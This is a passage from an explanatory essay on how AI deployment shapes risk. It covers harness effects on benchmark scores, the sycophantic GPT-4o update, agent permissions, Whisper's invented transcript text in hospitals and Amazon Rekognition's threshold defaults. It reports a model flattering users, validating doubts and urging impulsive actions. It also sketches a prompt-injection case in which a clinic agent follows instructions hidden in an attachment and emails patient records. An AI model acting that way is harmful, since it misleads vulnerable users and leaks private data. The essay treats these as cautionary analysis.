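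How much the harness matters seems to depend on the model. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 92% of the time in one harness and 70% in another, while GLM-5.1 varied by less than one point. DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes stable results across harnesses. Other developers could usefully publish this information. The choice of task matters too. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely model rankings agreed across harnesses and found scores of 0.15 on one benchmark and 0.85 on another, with higher scores meaning closer agreement.

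Even the computer an agent runs on can affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* kept the model, harness and tasks the same and changed only the computing resources available to the agent. The success rate on one benchmark was 6 points higher with unlimited resources than with strict limits. On another benchmark, five times as much memory added only about 1.5 points.

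Developers have a reason to publish results from a configuration that suits their model. *AI as systems, not just models* argues that a capability score in a model card is roughly the highest score that any system built on the model could achieve. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gives this some support. It found that developers' scores for Claude and Gemini models were 2 to 4 points above the best open-source results. But developers do not always find the best configuration. In *SWE-Serve* (2026), Claude Opus 5 scored 69.8% in Anthropic's own harness and 75.5% in a simple one designed for any model. A deployer should therefore assume that the published score came from a favourable set-up, and that its own set-up will often score lower and occasionally higher.

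Safety results can also change with the configuration. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports 60,112 tests of bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) on six leading models. The models answered either directly or through one of three harnesses. Two of the harnesses each lowered the average safety score across all models and tests by less than one point. The third, which splits a question among several copies of the model and combines their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points.

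Much of that drop may come from a change in the test. The third harness usually left out the answer options when it split up multiple-choice questions. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open questions could move scores by about 5 to 20 points. The scoring method also changed with the format, so these shifts do not show that the models became more or less safe.

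The averages do not show how much the effect differs between models. On the same sycophancy questions, the third harness lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A deployer using that harness could not have predicted from the average whether a particular model's score would rise or fall.

### Is safety a property of the model?

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. They think developers and policymakers mistakenly look for safety in the model itself.

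Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to lure someone to a harmful web page. The email may contain only a request to a colleague to open a link before a deadline. The harm is in the linked page, which the model has no access to, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would also have to refuse to write ordinary ones. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, in tools such as email scanners.

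Despite its broad title, the essay is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor say its argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They also accept that developers should train models to refuse requests for material that is harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children. They leave aside people's overreliance on flawed legal or medical advice, where they think studying the model makes sense.

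Cullen O'Keefe, who researches AI law, replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use. He thinks choosing between them takes skill and that blanket statements ruling out any of these levels are unhelpful. This is compatible with much of the original essay, because training a model to refuse some requests can reduce harm wherever it is used without guaranteeing that any particular deployment is safe.

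The sepsis model supports O'Keefe's point, although it failed because it was inaccurate, not because it was misused. Epic's changes to the model improved results at all four hospital systems, despite the differences between them. But each hospital still had to find its own threshold and decide how many false alarms its staff could handle, and Epic could not have settled those questions for all of them by changing the model.

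Engineers faced the same problem long before language models. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, note that the same humanoid robot poses different risks in a care home, where it may touch frail people, and in a factory, where the people most at risk are maintenance staff. A car industry standard lets engineers assess a component before they know which vehicle it will go into. McDermid and colleagues found this difficult even for an electric motor, because one car might have a motor on each wheel and another might have a single motor on the rear axle. Covering every possible arrangement was more complex than analysing one actual design.

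## Why developers cannot list every deployment in advance

A general-purpose language model can go into almost any product that handles text, so developers cannot list its uses the way engineers can list the ways to fit an electric motor into a car. Developers often describe the model's intended use in a phrase as broad as "general assistant".

No developer could list every deployment, the argument goes, because "general assistant" is a category, while each deployment is a particular combination of users, settings and software. There are too many combinations to test, and results from one are a poor guide to another, as the sepsis model's uneven performance at four hospital systems showed. People also find new uses after release, so even a complete list would soon be out of date. The number of combinations matters less to this argument than it first appears to, and the new uses matter more.

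### Counting the combinations

Predicting how a general assistant will behave in a deployment requires at least six facts about that deployment. The table gives five invented values for each fact.

| Feature | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Users | General public; office staff; nurses; teenagers; people in distress |
| Language | English; Spanish; Portuguese; another language; a mixture |
| Stakes | Amusement; lost time; money; a job or legal right; health |
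| Connected tools | None; web search; company files; email; payments |
| Integrator's instructions | None; tone only; one narrow task; role of adviser; role of companion |
| Human review | Every answer; a random sample; flagged answers; complaints only; none |

If deployments vary in six features with five possible values each, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. Testing each one on 100 graded cases would require 1,562,500 cases in total. At a minute per case, that is about 26,000 hours, or a year's full-time work for 13 people. Even with 100 cases per combination, a failure that occurs in 1% of answers has a 37% chance of not appearing in the tests for a given combination.

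A large company could still afford this, because software can do much of the grading. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, had language models sort messages from about 1.1 million conversations without anyone reading them. Judging whether medical advice is sound is harder than sorting messages by topic, but grading 1.5 million cases is still possible.

Testers can also reduce the number drastically with pairwise testing, a standard software method in which every value of each feature appears at least once with every value of each other feature. For the table above, this takes 25 combinations, or 2,500 graded cases. The method works well when a failure depends on one feature or on two together. But those 25 combinations include only a fifth of the possible sets of three values, so testers could easily miss a failure that arises only when teenagers write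 in Portuguese and nobody reviews the answers.

Many of the 15,625 combinations are also rare or harmless, so a developer that has to choose which to test will not necessarily miss anything important. The bigger problem is that a developer can vary only the features it has thought of, and each further feature with five values multiplies the total by five. The table omits conversation length, for instance, yet OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists stronger safeguards for long conversations among the improvements ChatGPT needed. The table also crudely puts most of the world's languages under a single value, although OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active users mainly use a language other than English.

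### The admission in Meta's model cards

Some developers openly concede that they cannot list every deployment in advance. Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, the card for an open-weight model, gives "assistant-like chat" as an intended use. *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E*, Meta's card for the untuned version of the same model, states that Meta's testing "has not covered, nor could it cover, all scenarios". Meta's *LLaMA Model Card* for the earlier Llama 2 has almost the same sentence and adds that all the testing had been in English.

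The admission is correct, but Meta used it for two generations of model with different abilities, so a deployer can't learn from it which scenarios the company left out. Other passages in the Llama 4 card are more useful. Meta evaluated the model in common applications, such as chatbots and tools that answer questions about images, together with Llama Guard 3, a separate filter that screens the model's inputs and outputs. A deployer that runs Llama 4 without a filter is therefore using a different system from the one in those tests. Meta also advises anyone building an application to create a test set for that use.

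Meta knew more about likely uses than the admission suggests. Its card includes a suggested system prompt, standing instructions that an integrator can place before every conversation. The prompt tells the model to notice when a user is looking for "chit-chat, emotional support, humor or venting", and to encourage people who only want someone to listen. Meta plainly expected some people to confide in Llama 4, though it could not have known who they would be or what they would say. Yet the three risk areas it singles out as critical are weapons, child safety and cyberattacks.

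### How people's use of ChatGPT changed

ChatGPT provides the best evidence of how uses develop after release, because OpenAI runs the service and can study it. Between June 2024 and June 2025, the number of messages sent each day from consumer accounts rose from 451 million to 2.6 billion. Chatterji and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, estimate that the share unrelated to work grew from 53% to 73%. Work messages more than tripled, but other messages grew much faster. Most of the shift came from existing users changing what they did, rather than from new users with different habits.

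More recent data suggest that people keep trying new tasks. OpenAI followed a sample of accounts created from October 2025 onwards and found that after six months users had tried twice as many distinct tasks as in their first 28 days. The measure counts every task a person has ever tried, so it cannot fall. Even so, a developer that studied only the first month would have missed about half of the tasks these people had tried by six months.

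Percentages can make personal conversations look unimportant. Chatterji and colleagues classified only 1.9% of messages as relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% as games and role play, and they concluded that companionship was a fairly small part of use. They rejected an earlier estimate, based on posts in online forums and articles, that therapy and companionship were the most common use of generative AI. They are probably right about the ranking, but 1.9% of the traffic in June 2025 would be about 50 million messages a day. A developer deciding what to test should consider that number as well as the share.

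A separate study by two outside researchers, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026), found a larger change. It covered the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid participants in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, with 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. In every country, the share of conversations in which people mainly shared feelings, statements or reflections grew from a few percent to roughly a fifth. The share also rose within the same group of 449 long-standing users, by an average of 13.7 percentage points between their first three active months and their last three.

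The participants came from a website for paid micro-work, and two-thirds were men, so the figures do not describe whole countries. They also cannot be compared directly with the 11% of messages that Chatterji and colleagues labelled "expressing", because the two teams defined the category differently and one counted messages while the other counted conversations.

The content of these conversations matters more for test design than their exact share. One of the researchers read 400 of them and found that nearly all included a request for information, advice or a task. One person listed symptoms before asking what a newly prescribed medicine does. A student in an exam period asked whether working only near deadlines was a good idea. A developer that tests emotional support in one set of conversations and factual accuracy in another would miss this mixture. Testing only in English would miss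 even more, because in India 69% of the expressive conversations were in English, compared with 89% of those in which someone asked ChatGPT to carry out a task.

Surveys give a rough idea of how common such uses are beyond ChatGPT. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, though the survey could not establish whether loneliness led them to AI or using AI made them lonelier.

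Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) classifies 27% of American adult internet users as "AI companion users". That label is too broad because it covers anyone who had used a chatbot for amusement in the previous six months. Only 20% of the group, or about 5% of adult internet users, had turned to a chatbot when lonely. The detailed answers came from 1,000 people whom the polling firm YouGov picked from more than 4,000 interviewed, according to Newsday. Eighty-three percent of the group had recently used ChatGPT, and only 8% had used Character.AI, a service built for conversations with invented characters. Those figures cover use for any purpose, but they suggest that people often seek companionship from products sold as general assistants.

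### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a faulty update that affected this growing area of use. It made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that went beyond flattery to validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

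OpenAI trains its models by rating their responses and making highly rated ones more likely. For this update, it added a rating based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new rating, combined with other changes, weakened the main rating, which had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the update's sycophancy. Results on its usual test sets generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release focused on malicious users, although the company also tested answers to high-stakes questions about suicide and health. No release test tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but a small trial with real users had gone well, so OpenAI released the update. A larger trial might not have helped, because a sycophantic model pleases people in the short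 run, and more approval ratings could have made the company more confident in the update.

OpenAI wrote that people had started to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had seen less of a year earlier and had not treated as a primary focus. This use made the model's sycophancy more serious, because a model that agrees with a person's reasons for stopping a medicine could put them in hospital, while one that overpraises a cover letter may lose them an interview.

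The growth of a new use is only partly convincing as an excuse. OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The company also had researchers working on emotional reliance, but had not made their work part of its release checks. A post on its community forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), links to studies of emotional use that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had published the month before the update. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes helping users make decisions as one of ChatGPT's goals, so someone who asks it whether to leave a marriage is using it as OpenAI intended.

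Once OpenAI began to treat such conversations as something to test, it could measure them and improve the results without a list of individual users or deployments. In October 2025, it estimated that 0.15% of users expressed suicidal intent in a given week and that another 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer calculated that each figure represents about 1.2 million people, since ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. The company also planned to cover these conversations in safety tests of later models, according to heise online's *ChatGPT*. The percentages warrant some caution because OpenAI set the standards and measured the improvement itself.

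### Tools and permissions

Companies can also create new uses by turning a language model into an agent, which means connecting it to software that acts on its output. The model produces requests, perhaps to search a database or send an email, and the software carries them out.

Suppose the rural clinic's supplier replaces the urgency classifier with an agent that can read messages, open patient records and send replies. Each permission is useful and fairly ordinary, but together they allow the agent to email a patient's test results to a stranger, perhaps one who claims to be the patient's daughter. If the model could only draft replies, a nurse would have a chance to notice the mistake before sending anything. An attacker could also hide instructions in an attached document, and the agent might follow them. The damage from this kind of attack, called prompt injection, depends largely on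 the permissions the clinic has granted, which the model's developer may never see.

A deployer who can connect a model to any of ten tools has 1,024 possible combinations. If each connected tool can be either limited to reading or allowed to make changes, there are 59,049. The deployer can switch from one combination to another in an afternoon without changing the model or its model card.

Long tasks also create more opportunities for mistakes, so a low error rate on single answers does not guarantee a low error rate on whole tasks. If an agent makes a harmful mistake at 1% of steps, and each step is independent of the others, it will make at least one in about 40% of 50-step tasks. The true figure could be lower or higher, because real agents sometimes correct their errors and sometimes build on them.

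Developers can still anticipate much about how their models will be deployed. In the Llama 4 card, Meta advises against deploying the model on its own and recommends protections for systems that connect it to outside tools. A company that trains a model to use email and payment tools knows that some deployers will connect it to them. It can test whether the model sends private information to strangers or makes purchases without asking, but it cannot know that one clinic keeps its test results in the same folder as its newsletter.

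### Foreseeing a class of use

A developer can prepare for a class of uses without foreseeing each instance, much as a carmaker can test side impacts without listing every junction where two cars might collide. So a developer is not excused just because nobody tested the exact circumstances of a failure, since that is true of most failures.

A developer can predict that upset teenagers will ask a general chatbot for advice without foreseeing each individual case. One such case might be a 16-year-old in Lahore who has spent three hours writing to the chatbot in a mixture of Urdu and English during exam week. The developer could still write several hundred varied conversations with upset teenagers and have specialists grade the model's answers. The results would not give the exact risk to the student in Lahore, especially if every conversation were short and in English, but they could show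 whether the model tends to agree with whatever a distressed user proposes.

Developers often encourage these classes of use and may profit from them. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the work-related share of consumer ChatGPT messages fell steadily between July 2024 and December 2025, which could help OpenAI's advertising business. A company that can earn money from personal use can reasonably pay to test it.

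A company that runs its own service can also watch for new uses. OpenAI's regularly updated *Signals individual data* (2026) covers conversation topics in individual accounts from July 2024 to September 2026. It excludes business accounts and OpenAI's coding agent, so it provides less information about the products that integrators build.

Monitoring how people use a model works only if the categories are fine enough. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella sorted their conversations into OpenAI's 24 topics, the results looked close to OpenAI's global figures. Local differences appeared when they used software to group similar conversations without preset topics. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest group in Pakistan, and self-reflection was among the five largest in Brazil. Questions about symptoms and questions about religious practice had both been counted under OpenAI's topic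 "practical guidance". The two researchers point out that a fixed set of topics is better at recognising uses that its designers anticipated. OpenAI could also group its own data without preset topics, but it would still detect a new use only after people had begun to rely on it.

### When ignorance is an excuse

Whether ignorance excuses a developer depends mainly on how easily the developer could have found out. If it stated honestly which conditions it had tested, a developer has a good excuse for not knowing about changes an integrator made later, such as the 500-character limit, or about permissions a clinic gave an agent two years after the model's release.

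A developer has an excuse when people invent a use that nobody had reason to expect, such as an insurer's attempt to predict claims from customers' emails. The excuse no longer holds once complaints, usage data or published research reveal the use, because the developer can then test it, warn against it or try to prevent it. The developer of an open-weight model may see little of what people do with it, but can still read published surveys.

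Ignorance of a use is a poor excuse when the developer advertised that use, designed the model for it, had evidence of it in its own data or avoided looking for such evidence. How hard a developer should look depends on its resources and on the possible harm. A small firm with one text classifier need not run studies on the scale of OpenAI's, but it can ask its first ten customers how they use the product.

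By this standard, OpenAI had a partial excuse in April 2025. It might reasonably have failed to predict that several changes that each looked beneficial alone would together make GPT-4o so sycophantic. It had much less excuse for not testing how the model responded to people seeking personal advice, because it already knew that people used the model for this. Judges face a related question about foreseeability in lawsuits over chatbot harm, but they apply different legal tests.

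Integrators and deployers should meet the same standard. The rural clinic and its supplier each knew part of what made the messaging product dangerous, and either could have discovered the danger by asking the other, without having to predict anything.

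## How warnings are lost between developer and deployer

The rural clinic's supplier could have learned about the clinic's patients by asking. In other cases, the developer has already foreseen the danger and published a warning, but organisations further along the chain still use the model in the way the developer advised against. This happened with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, and Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis service.

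### OpenAI's caution about Whisper

Whisper turns recorded speech into text. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio and released it in September 2022 as an open-weight model. OpenAI's *Model Card* recommends against using Whisper in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts", where inaccurate text could badly affect the outcome. It also strongly recommends that users test the model in their own setting before deploying it.

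When OpenAI released Whisper, it disclosed the fault that later caused the most concern. According to The Decoder's *Whisper*, the company warned that the model might transcribe words nobody had spoken, and blamed noisy training audio. It also said it was releasing Whisper primarily for research and as a basis for further work.

Still, the caution can be read in more than one way. Choosing a treatment is clearly a decision, but a company that only transcribes the conversation could tell itself that the doctor makes the decisions, even though the doctor's colleagues will later rely on the notes. OpenAI could have prevented this reading by naming medical records as an example.

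OpenAI also published more encouraging descriptions. The *Whisper* page on Hugging Face opens with a description of the model's strong ability to handle many datasets and domains without fine-tuning (further training on examples from a particular field). An engineer choosing a speech recogniser would probably remember that better than a recommendation further down the page.

Companies that supply Whisper to their own customers have passed on OpenAI's caution in different ways. DeepInfra repeats OpenAI's wording exactly. Microsoft writes on its *openai-whisper-large* page, last updated in April 2025, that Whisper "should be used with caution in high-risk domains". OpenAI had recommended against such uses, whereas Microsoft's wording allows them. NVIDIA calls its version "ready for commercial use", links to OpenAI's card, and tells customers that by downloading a model they assume the risk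 of any harm from its output. A hospital's engineers could get three different impressions of Whisper, depending on where they found it. IT Brew (2024) even attributed the softer phrase, "with caution in high-risk domains", to OpenAI.

### Whisper in hospitals

Nabla, a company with offices in France and the United States, built a medical note-taking tool on Whisper. Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported in an Associated Press investigation, *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*, that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using the tool. Nabla estimated that it had transcribed 7 million medical visits. Tom's Hardware gave higher figures from Nabla of over 45,000 clinicians and more than 85 health organisations.

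Nabla fine-tuned Whisper on medical language and added a step that summarises the conversation. Company officials told Burke and Schellmann that they knew Whisper could invent text and were working on the problem. But a doctor who uses Nabla's note-taking tool has no particular reason to look up the model card of a component inside it.

Nabla's main safeguard was requiring doctors to quickly edit and approve each note, although the company said this could change. Doctors could not compare the transcript with the recording, because Nabla's tool erased the audio for what its chief technology officer, Martin Raison, called "data safety reasons". William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected that "you can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth".

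Privacy is a serious reason to delete recordings of medical appointments, but without the audio, a doctor has to check the note from memory, perhaps after seeing several more patients. Most doctors would notice an invented medicine such as "hyperactivated antibiotics", which Whisper once produced, but they would be less likely to notice an invented remark that the patient had missed a few tablets, especially once the software had included it in a fluent summary.

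Deleting the recordings also makes it harder to learn from the 7 million visits. Nabla could count the corrections doctors make, but that count would leave out any invented text they missed. A hospital could get better evidence by asking some patients to let it keep their recordings for a few weeks and having someone compare them with the notes.

### How often Whisper invents text

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) is the most careful early measurement of the fault. The team used OpenAI's hosted version of Whisper to transcribe 13,140 recordings, averaging ten seconds each, from interviews with 437 people. They kept the default settings, except that they set the language to English. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain injury, often a stroke, and the rest were a control group.

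To find invented text, or hallucinations, the researchers transcribed the recordings in April 2023 and again in May. They expected real speech to produce much the same words both times and invented text to change. In one recording, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first transcript added text about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second added text about dipping sticks in egg wash. The team picked out recordings whose two transcripts differed by several words and contained more text than a human transcript, then checked them by hand.

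The researchers confirmed hallucinations in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. The true rate was probably higher, because the method missed any invented text that was identical in both runs. Across the two runs, 312 transcripts contained invented text, and 38% of those included something the researchers classed as harmful, such as violence, made-up health conditions or fake web addresses. Much of the rest was repetition or harmless nonsense.

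Whisper invented text in 1.7% of recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of recordings of the control group. The gap is fairly small, but it fits Koenecke and colleagues' explanation that pauses trigger the fault. On average, 41% of a recording from someone with aphasia contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% for the control group. The researchers expect similar problems for very old people and people speaking a second language, and clinics see many patients from both groups.

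The usual measure of a speech recogniser is its word error rate, roughly the share of words it gets wrong. This measure counts every mistake equally, so Whisper could beat its competitors on average and still be a poor choice for medical notes. When the team ran the 187 problem recordings through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, it found no comparable hallucinations. The comparison somewhat favours those services, because the researchers had chosen recordings on which Whisper failed, but it suggests that the fault is avoidable in speech recognition.

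When Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 recordings in December 2023, only 12 still produced hallucinations. The team attributed the improvement to updates OpenAI made in late November. A company running its own downloaded copy might have had to install such updates itself.

Burke and Schellmann reported much higher figures from people who used Whisper at work. One researcher at the University of Michigan found invented text in eight out of ten transcripts of public meetings. Such accounts are anecdotal, and Schellmann also co-wrote *Careless Whisper*, so the article and the study are not fully independent. But the figures conflict less than they seem to, because a meeting is much longer than a ten-second clip. A 15-minute appointment contains 90 ten-second stretches. If Whisper invented text in 1.4% of them, independently of one another, the chance of at least one invention would be 1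 − 0.986⁹⁰, or about 72%. At a tenth of that rate, it would still be about 12%. Nabla's tool uses an altered model, so neither percentage is an estimate for it, but a low rate per clip can still affect many appointments.

Later laboratory tests show that the weakness has persisted. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Barański and colleagues in which a newer version, Whisper large-v3, produced text for 40.3% of clips without speech. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured 86.88% for the same version on their own speechless clips. They reduced the rate to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal activity, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. These percentages don't apply to medical tools,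 because a consultation is mostly talk and a product may filter out silence before the audio reaches the model. But consultations include quiet stretches, such as when a doctor listens to a patient's chest.

Other developers may also have copied the fault into their own models. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that the developers of Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper trained them on transcripts that Whisper generated. A hospital using a product built on one of these models would be two or three companies away from OpenAI's original warning.

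OpenAI told Healthcare Brew (2024) that it took the issue seriously and was continually working to improve accuracy. It also told the Associated Press that it appreciated the researchers' findings and used feedback in model updates. Besides a better model, Koenecke and colleagues wanted OpenAI to change the default settings to make transcripts less random, and wanted users to be told that transcripts could contain invented text. A doctor could act on that warning even if the model never improved.

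### Rekognition's default setting

Amazon's customers can use Rekognition to search a collection of stored faces for one that resembles the face in a new photograph. The software gives each stored face a similarity score from 0 to 100% and hides any that score below a threshold. Amazon set the default threshold at 80% and let customers change it.

People can easily mistake a similarity score for the chance that a match is correct. *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, cautions that even 99% similarity does not guarantee a positive match. If the person in the photograph is not in the collection being searched, every match is wrong, whatever its score.

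The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, was an early police customer. According to Biometric Update, it uploaded 300,000 mugshots dating back to 2001. Route Fifty (2017), a publication for state and local officials, reported that police could use the service to identify alleged criminals "with no less than 80 percent accuracy". The figure matches the default threshold, and the writer had apparently mistaken a setting for a guarantee. An official who read the article would have thought that the software came with a minimum standard of accuracy, but the sheriff's office could have set the threshold to any level.

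Amazon's own publicity did little to correct this. Gizmodo reported that Amazon advertised Rekognition as making the "investigation and monitoring of individuals easy and accurate". *About-Face*, a timeline by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, describes a blog post that Amazon published with a police client. The post explained how to identify persons of interest and used a threshold of 85% in its example. A police force that wanted to copy the system would naturally have started with that number.

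### The test on members of Congress

In July 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) spent $12.33 testing Rekognition with its default settings. It searched a database it had built from 25,000 public arrest photos for the faces of all 535 members of Congress. The ACLU's *Amazon Facial Surveillance Technology Falsely Identifies 28 Members of Congress with Mugshots* reports that the software falsely matched 28 of them, about 5%, and that a disproportionate number were people of colour.

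Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the wrong threshold. In a blog post excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it argued that an 80% threshold suited a broad range of general uses but not public safety, for which it recommended 99%. A spokesperson had just recommended 95% or higher for police, and BuzzFeed News noted that the advice changed within a day. Amazon's statement that it "continued" to recommend 99% is also hard to reconcile with the 85% in its post for police.

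| Source of the threshold | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Rekognition's default | 80% |
| Amazon's blog post with a police client | 85% |
| Amazon's spokesperson, July 2018 | 95% or higher |
| Amazon's blog post, July 2018 | 99% |
| Washington County Sheriff's Office, early 2019 | None |
| Amazon's later policy guidelines | 99% |

The ACLU based its case on how customers used Rekognition. It ran its test with Amazon's default settings, and the ACLU of Northern California said the test mirrored how a sheriff's department in Oregon was using the product.

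As Amazon said, the test could not show how many false matches there would have been at a 99% threshold. The higher threshold would almost certainly have removed some of the false matches, perhaps all. But the ACLU was right about the more practical question of what happens when a customer keeps the default threshold. Amazon had chosen that default and knew that police were among its customers, so it could hardly call using it a researcher's mistake.

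A real police database might also have produced more false matches than the test did, because each extra photo is another chance of a false match. The sheriff's office held 12 times as many photos as the ACLU. If the chance of at least one false match is 5.2% with 25,000 photos, and the additional photos behave like the first ones, it rises to 1 − 0.948¹², or almost half, with 300,000. This is a rough extrapolation, but Amazon could not have given one default that carried the same risk for small and large collections.

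### A sheriff's office with no threshold

In early 2019, after researchers at the MIT Media Lab found that Rekognition's analysis of faces was less accurate for darker-skinned women, Amazon again responded that police should use a 99% confidence threshold. Gizmodo then asked the Washington County Sheriff's Office, the only police client Amazon had acknowledged, which threshold it used. A spokesperson replied, "We do not set nor do we utilise a confidence threshold." The office's system returned the five closest faces for every search, even when their scores were low. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) reports that Amazon had worked with the office to develop that system.

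The office had a reasonable argument for this arrangement. It regarded the results as leads and did not allow enforcement action based on a lead alone. One of its presentations showed a correct identification with a score of 96.03%, which a 99% threshold would have hidden. A detective with an unsolved case and time to check five faces may sensibly accept some false leads for a better chance of finding the right person.

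That argument is much weaker if the detective can't tell a strong lead from a weak one. Business Insider, summarising a Washington Post investigation, reported that deputies saw five possible matches but no confidence scores. Five faces appeared even when the suspect had never been arrested and was not in the database. According to Biometric Update's *Oregon police using Amazon facial biometrics with suspect sketches and dead bodies*, more than 150 officers made over 1,000 searches in a year, some using artists' sketches. Amazon told the Post that sketches did not break its rules, but that it expected police to "pay close attention to the confidence of any matches". The deputies could not have followed that advice without seeing the scores.

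The investigators had little other help using the software well. The sheriff's office told Gizmodo that Amazon had supplied documentation and technical support but had not trained them directly. An analyst in neighbouring Clackamas County had written that the documentation was "very lacking or wrong".

Amazon's reaction made its advice less clear. An executive defended the office on Twitter, saying that people reviewed every lead. The company then published policy guidelines stating that police should always use a 99% threshold when identifying people. It declined to tell Gizmodo whether it tracked customers' thresholds. It also said that a police force that ignored the 99% recommendation was not using Rekognition irresponsibly, so a force could fairly have concluded that the guideline was optional. Matt Cagle, a lawyer at the ACLU of Northern California, found it unacceptable for Amazon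 to cite guidelines that its customers might not follow.

### Amazon's policy on police use since 2020

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon barred police from using its face recognition software for a year. Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021) reports that Amazon later extended the moratorium until further notice. This went much further than recommending a threshold, because Amazon was now refusing to supply the software for a use it had previously promoted.

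The moratorium is narrower than its name implies. In a statement to Computer Weekly in early 2024, Amazon said it covered police departments' use of face comparison in connection with criminal investigations, and denied having relaxed it. The question arose because the US Department of Justice had disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition. Neither Amazon nor the department told FedScoop whether the project involved face recognition. Rekognition also analyses objects and scenes, so the FBI could use it without comparing any faces.

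Charles Forrest, a former Amazon employee, alleged in a lawsuit that the company had broken its moratorium on police use of Rekognition by selling the service to British police (Biometric Update, *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*). Amazon said in June 2024 that it was keeping to the moratorium.

Customers could still miss the policy if they relied on Amazon's general guidance. As of January 2026, AWS's guide recommended a 99% threshold and human review for law enforcement, suggested that 80% may be acceptable for personal photo collections, and left the choice to the customer. It did not mention the moratorium, so a police officer who read only that page would have learned how to configure a search but not that Amazon says it prohibits that search.

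Amazon could end its moratorium because it is voluntary. *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, September 2026) reported on a bill that would require explicit authorisation from Congress for federal biometric systems. It would apply to the agencies themselves, whichever company supplied their software.

### Why defaults and marketing outweigh a caution

A written caution works only if someone reads it, remembers it and has the power to act on it, whereas a default applies automatically. An engineer setting up a search tool may read the recommended threshold of 99% once, or never, but an unchanged default of 80% affects every search that officers make afterwards. People also tend to assume that manufacturers choose sensible defaults, and with most software they are right.

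Marketing and documentation often reach different people. A hospital manager deciding whether to buy a note-taking tool hears how much time it will save, while an engineer at the supplier reads in the documentation that the underlying model can invent text. The manager can refuse the purchase but may not know about the fault, and the engineer may have no say in which customers the company pursues.

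Companies also have an incentive to put warnings in the documentation rather than build them into the product. Publishing a caution takes a developer little effort, and the developer can cite it later if something goes wrong, whatever its legal effect. A stricter default could lose customers, because someone trying out a face search with a 99% threshold may see no results and conclude that the product doesn't work. An integrator has a similar reason not to have a note-taking tool interrupt doctors with warnings about possible transcript errors.

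Integrators are often in the best position to preserve a warning, because they can read the developer's documents and design the screen that the final user sees. They can build the warning into how the product works. For example, the invented urgency model's card excludes messages under ten words. The supplier's software could send those messages straight to a nurse without a score, so that nobody at the clinic would need to know about the exclusion. A transcription tool could mark any sentence it produced while nobody was speaking. A police search tool could show the score beside each face and report "no likely match" when all the scores were low.

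Developers can do some of this themselves when they run the service. Amazon could have required police customers to choose a threshold before their first search and explained what a lower one would mean. OpenAI has less control over downloaded copies of Whisper, but it still chooses their default settings. If a use is dangerous enough, a developer may need a restriction it can enforce by contract or by cutting off access.

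A stricter default is not always safer, since a transcription tool set to delete quiet passages might delete a patient's whispered answer. A deployer can't help choose a suitable setting unless the integrator tells it the setting exists.

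## Use policies, licences and contracts

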